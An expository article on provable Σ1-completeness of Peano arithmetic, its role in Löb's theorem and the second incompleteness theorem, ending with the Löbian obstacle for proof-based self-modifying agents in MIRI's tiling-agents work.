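# Provable Σ1-completeness of Peano arithmetic and its role in Löb's theorem

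## The 1930s: Peano arithmetic proves every true statement that a search could confirm

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiomatic theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It descends from axioms that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889, and logicians treat it as the usual test case for questions about what formal proof can achieve. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such theories cannot prove some true statements about numbers. But PA does prove every true statement of the form "there is a number such that ..." if a finite calculation can check whether any given number meets the condition. Logicians call this property Σ1-completeness ("sigma-one completeness").

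PA also proves this fact about itself, a result called provable Σ1-completeness. The proof of Löb's theorem uses one instance of it. Martin Löb published the theorem, which determines when PA can prove a sentence of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", in 1955. It later became important in the study of agents that act only on what they can prove. It rules out the direct way for such an agent to trust a successor, and it lets certain programs cooperate after reading each other's code. Plain Σ1-completeness comes before these results, and its proof needs little more than school arithmetic, worked out in many small steps.

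### Numbers, sentences and searches

The language of PA has symbols for zero, for successor (S, "plus one"), for addition and multiplication, and for "equals" and "less than", along with variables and the usual logical words: and, or, not, if–then, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Each number has a name in this language, its numeral. The numeral for 2 is SS0 and the numeral for 5 is SSSSS0; a digit inside a formula abbreviates its numeral. Textbooks differ slightly in their choice of basic axioms, but the following list is typical:

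- Sx = Sy → x = y; zero is not a successor; every number except zero is a successor.
- x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- x · 0 = 0, and x · Sy = (x · y) + x.
- x < y ↔ ∃z (Sz + x = y).

*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) has "at most" (≤) where the last line has "less than", but the difference doesn't matter. PA adds induction to these axioms, with one axiom for each formula φ(x): if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(Sx), then φ(x) holds for every x.

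A quantifier is bounded when it ranges only over numbers below a stated number, as in ∀y < 3. A bounded formula (Δ0) is one whose quantifiers are all bounded. Isaacson (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, shows that a finite calculation always settles whether a bounded sentence is true, because one can compute the terms, compare the resulting numbers, and replace each bounded quantifier with a finite list of cases. A Σ1 sentence is a bounded formula preceded by one unbounded "there is", and a Π1 sentence is a bounded formula preceded by one unbounded "for every". Several leading quantifiers of the same kind count as one, since a single number can bound all the others.

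Fermat's Last Theorem is a Π1 sentence once powers are expressed through addition and multiplication. Its negation, "there is a counterexample", is Σ1. Isaacson uses the theorem to illustrate an asymmetry that David Hilbert had noticed. We can calculate whether four particular numbers are a counterexample, but checking cases this way can never confirm that no counterexample exists. A computer that tries candidates one after another will eventually confirm a true Σ1 sentence, but its search for a counterexample to a true Π1 sentence never ends.

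### Proofs as numbers

Hilbert also saw that checking a formal proof is finite and mechanical, like checking a sum. According to Isaacson, he did not see that a proof can simply be a number. Gödel saw this and assigned numbers to symbols, formulas and proofs.

Knight (2023), in *The Gödel Incompleteness Theorems*, uses an especially simple code in which each of the language's thirteen symbols stands for a digit in base 13. Zero has the digit 1 and the equals sign has the digit ten, so the formula 0 = 0 has the digits 1, ten, 1, which make the number 169 + 130 + 1 = 300. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of logic. One of the thirteen symbols marks where each formula ends, so a whole proof can also be coded as one very large number.

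"The number y codes a proof of the formula with code x" is then a statement about two numbers, and a long but routine construction expresses it in the language of PA as a formula Proof(y, x). The sentence □φ is ∃y Proof(y, n), where n is the code of φ. It is essentially a Σ1 sentence. Isaacson's version of Proof contains a few more unbounded "there is" quantifiers, but he moves them to the front and merges them into one.

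Three things are easy to confuse here. "PA proves φ" is a fact about PA, namely that a certain finite list of formulas exists. "φ is true" is a fact about the natural numbers. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which may itself be true or false, provable or unprovable. Knight proves that □φ is true exactly when PA proves φ. Whether PA proves □φ is a separate question, which Σ1-completeness answers when PA proves φ. In that case □φ is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves □φ as well. The truth of φ plays no part in this argument, and if φ is true but PA does not prove it, □φ is false.

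### The proof, from equations upwards

The theorem is that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. The argument climbs from the simplest sentences to the most complex.

Take equations between terms without variables. PA can compute the value of any such term, because the axioms for addition move one S at a time from the second number to the outside:

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0.

That proves 2 + 2 = 4, using x + Sy = S(x + y) twice and x + 0 = x once. The axioms for multiplication reduce products to sums in the same way. If two terms have the same value, PA proves that each equals the same numeral, and hence that they equal each other.

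PA refutes a false equation such as 3 = 1 by removing successor symbols from both sides. From SSS0 = S0, the first axiom gives SS0 = 0, which is impossible because zero is not a successor.

True inequalities reduce to true equations. For example, 4 < 5 holds because S0 + 4 = 5. Refuting false inequalities requires a lemma, which is used again later for the bounded quantifiers. For each particular number k, PA proves that anything less than k is one of 0, 1, ..., k − 1. For k = 3, suppose y < 3, so that Sz + y = 3 for some z. If y is not zero, it is Sw for some w, and then S(Sz + w) = SSS0. Removing one S from each side leaves Sz + w = 2, so w < 2. By the same step, w is either 0 or the successor of something less than 1, and anything less than 1 is either 0 or the successor of something less than 0. Nothing is less than 0, because a sum that begins with Sz is always a successor. So y is 0,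 1 or 2. PA can then refute 5 < 3, because 5 would have to equal 0, 1 or 2, and PA has already refuted all three equations.

If "A and B" is true, both halves are true and so have proofs, which combine into a proof of the whole. If "A or B" is true, a proof of a true half also proves the whole. The standard laws move negations inward ("not both" becomes "not the one or not the other", and "not every y < k has the property" becomes "some y < k lacks the property") until they apply only to equations and inequalities, which the earlier steps cover.

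As the Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* explains, a bounded "for every" expands into a finite conjunction. A bounded "there is" expands into a finite disjunction. For example, ∀y < 3 (y·y < 5) becomes three cases: 0·0 = 0, and 0 < 5 because 5 + 0 = 5; 1·1 = 1, and 1 < 5 because 4 + 1 = 5; and 2·2 = 4, and 4 < 5 because 1 + 4 = 5. By the lemma, PA also proves that any y < 3 is 0, 1 or 2, so the general sentence follows.

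Only the leading "there is" remains to be handled. If ∃x θ(x) is true and θ is bounded, then θ(n) is true for some actual number n. PA proves θ(n) by the argument above, and ∃x θ(x) follows by pure logic. For ∃x (x + x = 4), the witness is 2, and the proof adds one step to the equations that prove 2 + 2 = 4. The witness can be arbitrarily large, and a proof built this way grows with the calculation it copies.

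### Induction plays no part inside PA

Freund points out that the argument uses induction only outside the theory, in the reasoning of whoever proves the theorem. That reasoning uses the lemma for 2 to prove the lemma for 3, and results about shorter sentences to prove results about longer ones. It produces a separate formal proof for each number k, so no single proof has to cover all k at once, and none of the proofs contains an induction axiom.

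So the theorem already holds for the theory left when induction is removed from PA. Raphael Robinson introduced this theory, called Q, in 1950. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) explains that the name was chosen because Peano arithmetic was then called P and Q is the next letter. Q is so weak that it cannot prove x + y = y + x in general, although it proves every numerical instance, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. Hetzl (2026), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, shows that the general law is unprovable by adding two elements a and b to the natural numbers, each its own successor. With sums and products suitably defined, all the axioms of Q hold, yet a + b is a and b + a is b.

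The proof needs even less than Q. Isaacson and Knight both use a weaker theory of Robinson's called R, whose axioms are little more than an infinite list of correct sums, correct products and true inequations between numerals, plus the lemma about "one of 0, 1, ..., k".

All these versions descend from the representability theorem in Gödel's 1931 paper, although Gödel worked in a system richer than Peano arithmetic and the label Σ1 came later. He showed that for every primitive recursive relation between numbers, meaning one that a certain standard kind of calculation can decide, there is a formula whose true instances the system proves and whose false instances it refutes. If some number satisfies such a relation, the system proves that instance and can then prove that such a number exists, which is essentially Σ1-completeness. Gödel needed the theorem for the relation "y codes a proof of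 x", so that whenever the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.

### Halting programs

The run of a halting program can be recorded as a finite list of its states, from the first to the one in which it stops. Like a proof, this record can be coded as a number and checked mechanically. "Program e halts on input x" is therefore a Σ1 sentence, ∃s T(e, x, s), where Stephen Kleene's relation T holds when s codes a complete halting run of e on x.

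Σ1-completeness implies that whenever a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it halts, using the record of the run. For example, a program that starts at 3 and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 has the record 3, 2, 1, 0. The proof shows that the first entry is 3, that each later entry is one less than the entry before, and that the last entry is 0, so a halting record exists. The proof for a program that runs for a billion steps is much longer but uses the same method.

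The Open Logic Project's *Q is C.e.-Complete* adds the converse, that if Q proves a program halts, the program does halt, because Q's axioms are true. A program run on its own code therefore halts exactly when Q proves the corresponding sentence. As Hetzl points out, a procedure for deciding which sentences Q proves would then settle questions that no algorithm can settle, including the halting problem. So no such procedure exists, even for a theory as weak as Q.

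### Why the result stops at Σ1

PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, though it does not prove every true one. If ∀x θ(x) is false, some number n is a counterexample, so PA proves ¬θ(n) and therefore refutes ∀x θ(x). Freund concludes that a consistent theory containing Q never proves a false Π1 sentence, because it would also refute that sentence.

No single number can confirm a true Π1 sentence ∀x θ(x). PA proves each of θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on, but these infinitely many proofs do not by themselves give a finite proof of the whole sentence. Q, for example, proves every numerical instance of x + y = y + x but not the general law. PA proves that law by induction, but induction does not close every such gap.

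If PA is consistent, it does not prove every true sentence of the form "this program never halts". If it did, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all PA proofs for a proof that it never halts. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof, and the answer would be right by Freund's corollary. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide the halting problem. *On the Notions of Rudimentarity, Primitive Recursivity and Representability of Functions* (2019) makes a parallel point about proofs in Q. Q proves φ exactly when Q proves that φ is provable in Q, but no formula can be used in Q to distinguish the sentences Q proves from those it does not.

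The standard example of such a gap is Con(PA), the sentence stating that PA is consistent. It is the negation of □(0 = 1), or equivalently "for every number y, y does not code a proof of 0 = 1", so it is Π1. If Con(PA) were false, some number would code a proof of 0 = 1, and PA could verify that it does. Almost all mathematicians hold that Con(PA) is true. If it is, PA proves of each individual number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove Con(PA).

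The obstacle, as with Q and addition, is that PA has unintended models. Isaacson describes structures that satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of them, such an element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This does not mean that PA is inconsistent, because a nonstandard number does not encode an actual proof, as Sevilla Molina and Eric B explain in *Standard provability predicate*.

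## 1939 to 1960: arithmetic proves this about itself, and Löb's theorem follows

Gödel's 1931 paper proved the first incompleteness theorem in full but only sketched the second. For PA, the proof of the first theorem uses a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬□G means "PA does not prove G". If PA proves G, then □G is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves □G by Σ1-completeness. But PA then also proves ¬□G, which follows from G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

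For the second theorem, Gödel proposed to repeat this reasoning inside the theory. PA would then prove Con(PA) → ¬□G, and hence Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. The outside argument goes from "PA proves G" to "PA proves □G", so the inside argument requires PA to prove □G → □□G, and it is far from obvious that PA does.

Kurahashi (2019) recounts in *A note on derivability conditions* that Gödel promised the details in a later paper, which never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. They listed conditions on the formula that expresses provability and showed that the second theorem follows from them.

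### Henkin's question and the three conditions

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that asserts its own provability, that is, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Gödel's reasoning about G doesn't settle the question. H is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't, and neither case leads to a contradiction.

Georg Kreisel gave the first response in 1953, as Bailitis (2024) describes in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*. He constructed two formulas for provability, one that makes Henkin's sentence provable and one that makes it independent. He left the question open for the standard formula and expected it to be difficult. Löb (1955) answered it in the four-page *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showing that PA proves H. An earlier version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested the general statement now called Löb's theorem: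 if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Henkin's sentence is a special case because PA proves □H → H.

The proof uses three properties of □, now called the derivability conditions:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Kurahashi credits the first two to Hilbert and Bernays and the third to Löb. The first is Σ1-completeness applied to the sentence □φ. The second holds because PA can prove that a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. The third is harder to prove and is usually derived from a more general result.

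### Provable Σ1-completeness

PA proves φ → □φ for every Σ1 sentence φ. Kurahashi attributes this general form to Solomon Feferman's 1960 paper on the arithmetization of metamathematics. Feferman proved the stronger result that PA proves φ → □_Q φ, where □_Q means provability in Q, the theory without induction. The third condition is the case where the Σ1 sentence is □φ, and it holds for any sentence φ because □φ is always Σ1.

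For many sentences φ, the implication φ → □φ is trivial to prove in PA. If φ is a true Σ1 sentence, PA proves φ and therefore □φ, so the implication follows. It also follows if PA refutes φ. The remaining cases are the false Σ1 sentences that PA cannot refute, such as □(0 = 1), and these are the ones that matter for incompleteness. No actual number is a witness for such a sentence, so we cannot build the required proof by copying a calculation and must instead reason within PA about an arbitrary witness.

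This calls for some notation. If x is a variable, □(ẋ + ẏ = ż) means that PA proves the sentence obtained by writing the numerals for x, y and z in those places. It is a formula about three numbers. When they are 2, 3 and 5, it states that PA proves SS0 + SSS0 = SSSSS0. The first step towards the theorem is that PA proves

x + y = z → □(ẋ + ẏ = ż).

The proof is by induction on y. When y is 0, z equals x, and the sentence ẋ + 0 = ẋ is an instance of the axiom x + 0 = x. Now suppose the claim holds for y, and let w be x + y. Then there is a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ẇ. Adding the axiom instance ẋ + Sẏ = S(ẋ + ẏ) and replacing equals by equals gives a proof of ẋ + Sẏ = Sẇ. Since the numeral for a successor is S followed by the previous numeral, this is the required sentence for y + 1. PA can prove that the longer list of formulas is still a proof, so it can carry out the whole induction.

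Multiplication works the same way, using the result for addition to get from x · y to x · y + x. If x < y, then Sz + x = y for some z, so PA proves that equation between numerals, and the inequality follows. If x and y are different, one is less than the other, so PA also proves that their numerals are unequal.

For a bounded "for every", suppose that PA already proves θ(y) → □θ(ẏ). The claim is then

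∀y < x θ(y) → □(∀y < ẋ θ(y)),

and the induction is on x. Nothing is less than 0, so the first case is immediate. For the next, if θ holds of everything less than x + 1, it holds of everything less than x, and it holds of x. The induction hypothesis supplies a proof for the numbers below x, the assumption about θ supplies a proof of θ(ẋ), and the two combine because PA proves that anything less than x + 1 is either less than x or equal to x.

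Finally, suppose ∃x θ(x), with θ bounded, and take an x that satisfies θ. Then □θ(ẋ) holds. Since θ(ẋ) implies ∃x θ(x) by pure logic, □∃x θ(x) holds too.

The steps are the same as in the proof of plain Σ1-completeness, which needed induction only outside PA. Here PA must prove a single sentence that covers every x, including any nonstandard elements of a model. The outside induction on numbers therefore becomes an induction inside PA. The induction on the structure of formulas stays outside, since each Σ1 sentence φ has its own PA proof of φ → □φ.

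Working through every kind of formula is laborious, and Wilfried Buchholz found a shorter route in lecture notes from 1993. Buchholz's argument uses only versions of the first two derivability conditions that allow variables, such as "if PA proves φ(x) for all x, then PA proves □φ(ẋ) for all x", and does not require analyzing coded proofs. Kurahashi assumes even less, only the ordinary first condition and the rule that if PA proves φ(x) → ψ(x), then it proves □φ(ẋ) → □ψ(ẋ). In the induction for addition, Kurahashi replaces x + Sy with Sx + y, which names the same number, moving one successor symbol at a time until an equation between numerals is left. Bounded quantifiers never come up because Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that every Σ1 formula is equivalent to a statement that certain polynomial equations have a solution.

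### Löb's derivation of the third condition

Löb did not have to start from sums and products, because Hilbert and Bernays had already shown that PA proves

f(x) = 0 → □(f(ẋ) = 0)

for every primitive recursive function f. Suppose now that f(x) = 0 for some x. Then PA proves f(ẋ) = 0 for that x, and "there is an x with f(x) = 0" follows by logic. So PA proves

∃x (f(x) = 0) → □∃x (f(x) = 0).

To get the third condition, let f(x) be 0 when x codes a proof of φ and 1 otherwise. Then ∃x (f(x) = 0) is the sentence □φ, and the implication becomes □φ → □□φ. The second displayed line is provable Σ1-completeness for sentences of the form ∃x (f(x) = 0). It appeared five years before Feferman's paper, though Löb used it only for □φ.

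### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's proof needs a sentence X for which PA proves X ↔ (□X → φ). Gödel's method of self-reference provides one. It starts with the formula "if PA proves the result of putting the numeral for a into the formula with code a, then φ" and replaces a with the numeral for this formula's own code. The result amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then φ".

Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following:

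1. X ↔ (□X → φ), by the choice of X.
2. □X → □(□X → φ), from line 1 by the first and second conditions.
3. □X → (□□X → □φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □X → □□X, **by the third condition**.
5. □X → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □X → φ, from line 5 and the assumption □φ → φ.
7. X, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □X, from line 7 by the first condition.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses provable Σ1-completeness only at line 4, to get □X → □□X. It does not use X → □X, since X is not a Σ1 sentence in general.

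Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language that follows the same reasoning. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. This is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. With truth in place of provability, the assumption used at line 6 becomes "if A is true, then A", which is trivial. With provability it is □φ → φ, an instance of reflection, and Löb's theorem shows that PA proves this only when it proves φ. Therefore, although PA proves φ → □φ for every Σ1 sentence φ, it does not always prove the converse. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove □φ → φ when φ is 0 = 1.

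The proof can also be carried out inside PA, which gives the formalized theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that the third condition, □φ → □□φ, can be recovered from it. Let ψ be "φ and □φ". PA proves that φ implies □ψ → ψ, because □ψ implies □φ. So □φ implies □(□ψ → ψ), which implies □ψ by the formalized theorem, and □ψ implies □□φ. Given the first two conditions, the third is therefore equivalent to the formalized theorem, so no proof of that theorem can do without it.

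### The second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in PA to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(PA). If PA proves Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem PA proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's paper does not draw this conclusion. It also follows directly from the three conditions, by an argument that the philosopher Richard Heck posted to a mailing list for logicians. In a reply, *The Derivability Conditions*, Sambin (2012) said that the argument sounded like folklore but could not recall a published version. The argument uses Gödel's sentence G. PA proves G → ¬□G, so by the first and second conditions it proves □G → □¬□G. The third condition gives □G → □□G. PA therefore proves that if G is provable, so is a contradiction. Hence PA proves Con(PA) → ¬□G, and so Con(PA) → G. This completes Gödel's sketch, which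 needed □G → □□G.

The same reasoning shows why φ → □φ can be unprovable in PA when φ is not Σ1. PA proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). If PA also proved Con(PA) → □Con(PA), it would refute its own consistency. PA's axioms are true, so it cannot do this, and Con(PA) → □Con(PA) is unprovable in PA.

### What each condition contributes

Logicians test the conditions by looking for formulas that satisfy some of them but for which the theorem fails. Provability in Q is an example that fails only the first condition. As Kurahashi points out, PA proves φ → □_Q φ for Σ1 sentences, and □_Q respects modus ponens, so the second and third conditions hold. The first fails because PA proves many sentences that Q does not. The theorem fails for □_Q because PA proves that Q is consistent.

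Andrzej Mostowski gave a simple example that violates only the second condition. Let a sentence count as provable if it has a PA proof and is not the sentence 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this definition picks out exactly the theorems of PA. It satisfies provable Σ1-completeness in full, and PA trivially proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. But it is consistent with PA that every sentence except 0 = 1 counts as provable, in which case modus ponens would fail. So provable Σ1-completeness alone does not yield the second incompleteness theorem in its usual form.

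J. Barkley Rosser's version of provability is a more serious test. In it, φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, this too picks out exactly its theorems. PA has a proof of ¬(0 = 1), with some code k. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k therefore doesn't count, and PA can check one by one that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1. So PA proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense, and at least one of the second and third conditions must fail.

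Which one fails depends on details such as the order in which the formula lists proofs. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022) summarize the results in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics*. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna constructed Rosser formulas that satisfy the second condition, as did Toshiyasu Arai, who also constructed another that satisfies the third. All of these formulas are Σ1 and satisfy the first condition. Those that satisfy the first two conditions show that Löb's proof needs the third, because without it a theory can prove its own consistency when consistency is expressed using a formula that correctly identifies every theorem and respects modus ponens.

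Löb's theorem needs less than full provable Σ1-completeness. Kurahashi constructed a Σ1 formula P that satisfies all three derivability conditions, but for some Σ1 sentence σ, PA does not prove σ → P(σ).

The construction defines P and σ together so that σ is equivalent to "a proof of ¬σ comes before any proof of σ", and P excludes any proof that comes after a proof of ¬σ. PA therefore proves σ → ¬P(σ). If PA also proved σ → P(σ), it would prove ¬σ, and Kurahashi shows that it does not.

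Conversely, Feferman's 1960 paper gives a formula that satisfies provable Σ1-completeness but not the third condition, and PA proves its own consistency when consistency is expressed with that formula. The third condition can fail because the formula is not Σ1, so the condition is no longer an instance of provable Σ1-completeness. For the standard □, *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2026) still describes Σ1-completeness with variables as the normal way to prove the third condition.

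### Weaker theories

PA has far more induction than the argument needs, but a weaker theory can have too little. One difficulty is the size of the codes. In the base-13 code described earlier, the numeral for n has n + 1 digits, so its code is at least 13ⁿ. A theory that cannot prove these powers exist cannot prove that every number has a numeral. Shorter numerals, built by doubling, avoid this problem, but checking a bounded quantifier case by case can still require a very long proof.

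The theory IΔ0 keeps induction only for bounded formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three conditions and the formalized version of Löb's theorem hold once IΔ0 is extended with an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. They also hold with a weaker axiom, Ω1, which states only that x raised to the power log x exists.

Santos (2023), in *On Notions of Provability*, lists as an open problem whether the third condition holds for IΔ0 alone, and calls the condition very sensitive to the choice of theory. Santos studies it in a theory designed to match the functions a computer can calculate with memory proportional to the length of the input. The condition holds there if one of the theory's functions turns any axiom into a proof that the axiom is provable. This assumption is unnecessary for provability from a finite list of axioms.

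### Computer-checked proofs

Lawrence Paulson produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's development in 2024. In another proof assistant, Coq (since renamed Rocq), Bailitis derived Löb's theorem from the three conditions and defined a candidate formula for provability, but left proving the third condition for that formula to future work. Bailitis also used Mostowski's trick to show that it isn't enough for a formula to identify the theorems correctly, so the detailed construction is necessary.

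Foundation, a library for the Lean proof assistant by Saito and Noguchi (2023) in *Formalized Formal Logic*, includes provable Σ1-completeness as a separate theorem, documented in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. The library works in IΣ1, the fragment of PA that has induction only for Σ1 formulas. The proof takes an arbitrary model of IΣ1, possibly nonstandard, and shows that whenever a Σ1 sentence holds in the model, the statement that the sentence is provable holds there too. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory proves whatever holds in all its models, so IΣ1 proves this implication. The second incompleteness theorem follows for every consistent theory that contains IΣ1 and has a suitably simple list of axioms. None of these developments limits the length of a proof, whereas programs with finite running time require a version that does.

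## From 2013: why an agent that acts on proofs cannot simply trust a successor like itself

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The paper describes a problem that Löb's theorem poses for an agent that can rewrite its own program or build another agent, but does so only when it can prove that the result will serve its goal. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves a successor with the same kind of rule and the same goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design does not approve such a successor.

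### The model and the obstacle

The agent has a goal G and a theory T, which contains PA and a description of the agent's surroundings. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of b → G (if b happens, then G holds).

Suppose the action is to build a successor with the same rule. If the agent could foresee everything the successor would do, it could check each action separately. But a successor that thinks faster or knows more will do things the agent can't foresee, so the agent has to argue from the rule alone:

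1. If the successor takes action b, it has found a proof in T of b → G. Hence □_T(b → G).
2. What T proves is true, so b → G.
3. The successor takes action b, so G.

The agent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's program, and line 3 is simple logic. Line 2 needs an instance of reflection, □_T(b → G) → (b → G), for every action b open to the successor. Since the agent acts only on proofs in T, T must prove all these instances.

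By Löb's theorem, T then proves b → G for every b. If b is "flood the city" and G is "nobody drowns", T proves that nobody drowns if the city floods, and the agent's rule permits the flood. An ordinary theory such as PA doesn't prove the required instances, so an agent that uses one can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

Line 4 of Löb's proof uses the third condition, with b → G in place of φ. The sentence b → G can have any form, so the obstacle arises whatever the goal is.

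*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with expected utilities. Its agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it does at least as well as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. If T proved the reflection needed to approve a successor of this kind, T would prove, by Löb's theorem, that every action does at least as well as the successor's default, so the default would be the worst available choice.

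Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. They also find that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory would let it prove anything, so it can't rule out that it might approve the best possible policy by luck if it stays unchanged.

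### Chains of theories

The simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ every instance of reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because line 2 needs only reflection for T₆, which T₇ has as an axiom schema. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because T₇ is proving reflection for T₆ rather than for itself.

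But the successor can approve only an agent that uses T₅, and after seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC and can't justify another in this way. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed an endless chain of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories are consistent but prove some false statements. According to Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency, but every true theory has it, and proving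 a theory sound also proves it 2-consistent. So no program can list an endless chain of sufficiently strong true theories in which each proves the next one sound.

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano therefore sought a weaker guarantee. They built an infinite chain of true theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. Whether this helps an agent depends on how much it can trust a theory that it knows only to be consistent.

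### What consistency is enough for

Write T + Con(T) for the theory T with its own consistency added as an axiom. When T is PA, this is PA+1. Let φ be a Π1 sentence, and reason in T + Con(T):

1. Suppose that □_T φ, and suppose that φ is false.
2. Then ¬φ is a true Σ1 sentence, so □_T ¬φ **by provable Σ1-completeness**.
3. T therefore proves both φ and ¬φ, so □_T(0 = 1).
4. This contradicts Con(T), so φ is true.

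Hence T + Con(T) proves □_T φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. Plain Σ1-completeness isn't enough for line 2, because the agent doesn't know whether φ is false and so must prove the implication ¬φ → □_T ¬φ. Conversely, reflection for the single sentence 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), so trusting a theory on Π1 sentences is equivalent to believing it consistent.

"Never cause harm" is a goal of this kind if a computation can determine what has happened up to any given time. It requires that for every time t, no harm has occurred by t, so a single counterexample would show that the goal has failed. If the successor proves in T that action b never causes harm, an agent that uses T + Con(T) can conclude that b never will. The successor's theory is still weaker than the agent's, but in Fallenstein and Christiano's endless chain, an agent using any theory can trust the next one in this way, so it can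 justify any number of rewrites.

"Eventually do the task" is different because it means that the task is done at some time, which is a Σ1 sentence. If this sentence is false, its negation is a true Π1 sentence, which T may be unable to prove, so T may prove the false sentence and still be consistent. For example, if PA is consistent, so is PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). This theory proves that a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will succeed, but the search runs forever.

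T + Con(T) can't prove reflection for all Σ1 sentences by another route either. If it could, it would prove reflection for the Σ1 sentence ¬Con(T). Since it also proves Con(T), it would then prove that T doesn't refute Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

A deadline removes the difficulty, because "The task is done by time 1,000" is a bounded sentence, and trust in Π1 claims covers bounded sentences. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has a similar effect. Fallenstein and Soares consider the claim that an action earns at least as much total discounted reward as the default. They restate it as the claim that, for all times t and t′, the action's discounted rewards up to t plus the largest discounted rewards still possible after t are at least the default's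 discounted rewards up to t′. If a program can compute the rewards and their weights exactly, it can check each pair of times, so the claim is Π1.

### The procrastination paradox

Even if an agent could trust claims that something will eventually happen, doing so would be dangerous. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later step is the same, so it waits forever.

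An agent that trusts its successor only on Π1 claims can't infer "the button gets pressed" from "my later self will have a proof that the button gets pressed", because that inference is reflection for a Σ1 sentence. The agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

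### Giving up the third condition

Löb's proof needs the third condition, so it does not apply to a notion of provability that lacks it. But an agent using such a notion would also lose the argument from consistency to trust, which uses provable Σ1-completeness at line 2. The Rosser formulas that satisfy the first two conditions are an example. PA proves its own consistency in their sense, but when a formula P lacks provable Σ1-completeness, a proof of ¬P(0 = 1) gives the agent no general way to get from P(φ) to φ, even when φ is Π1.

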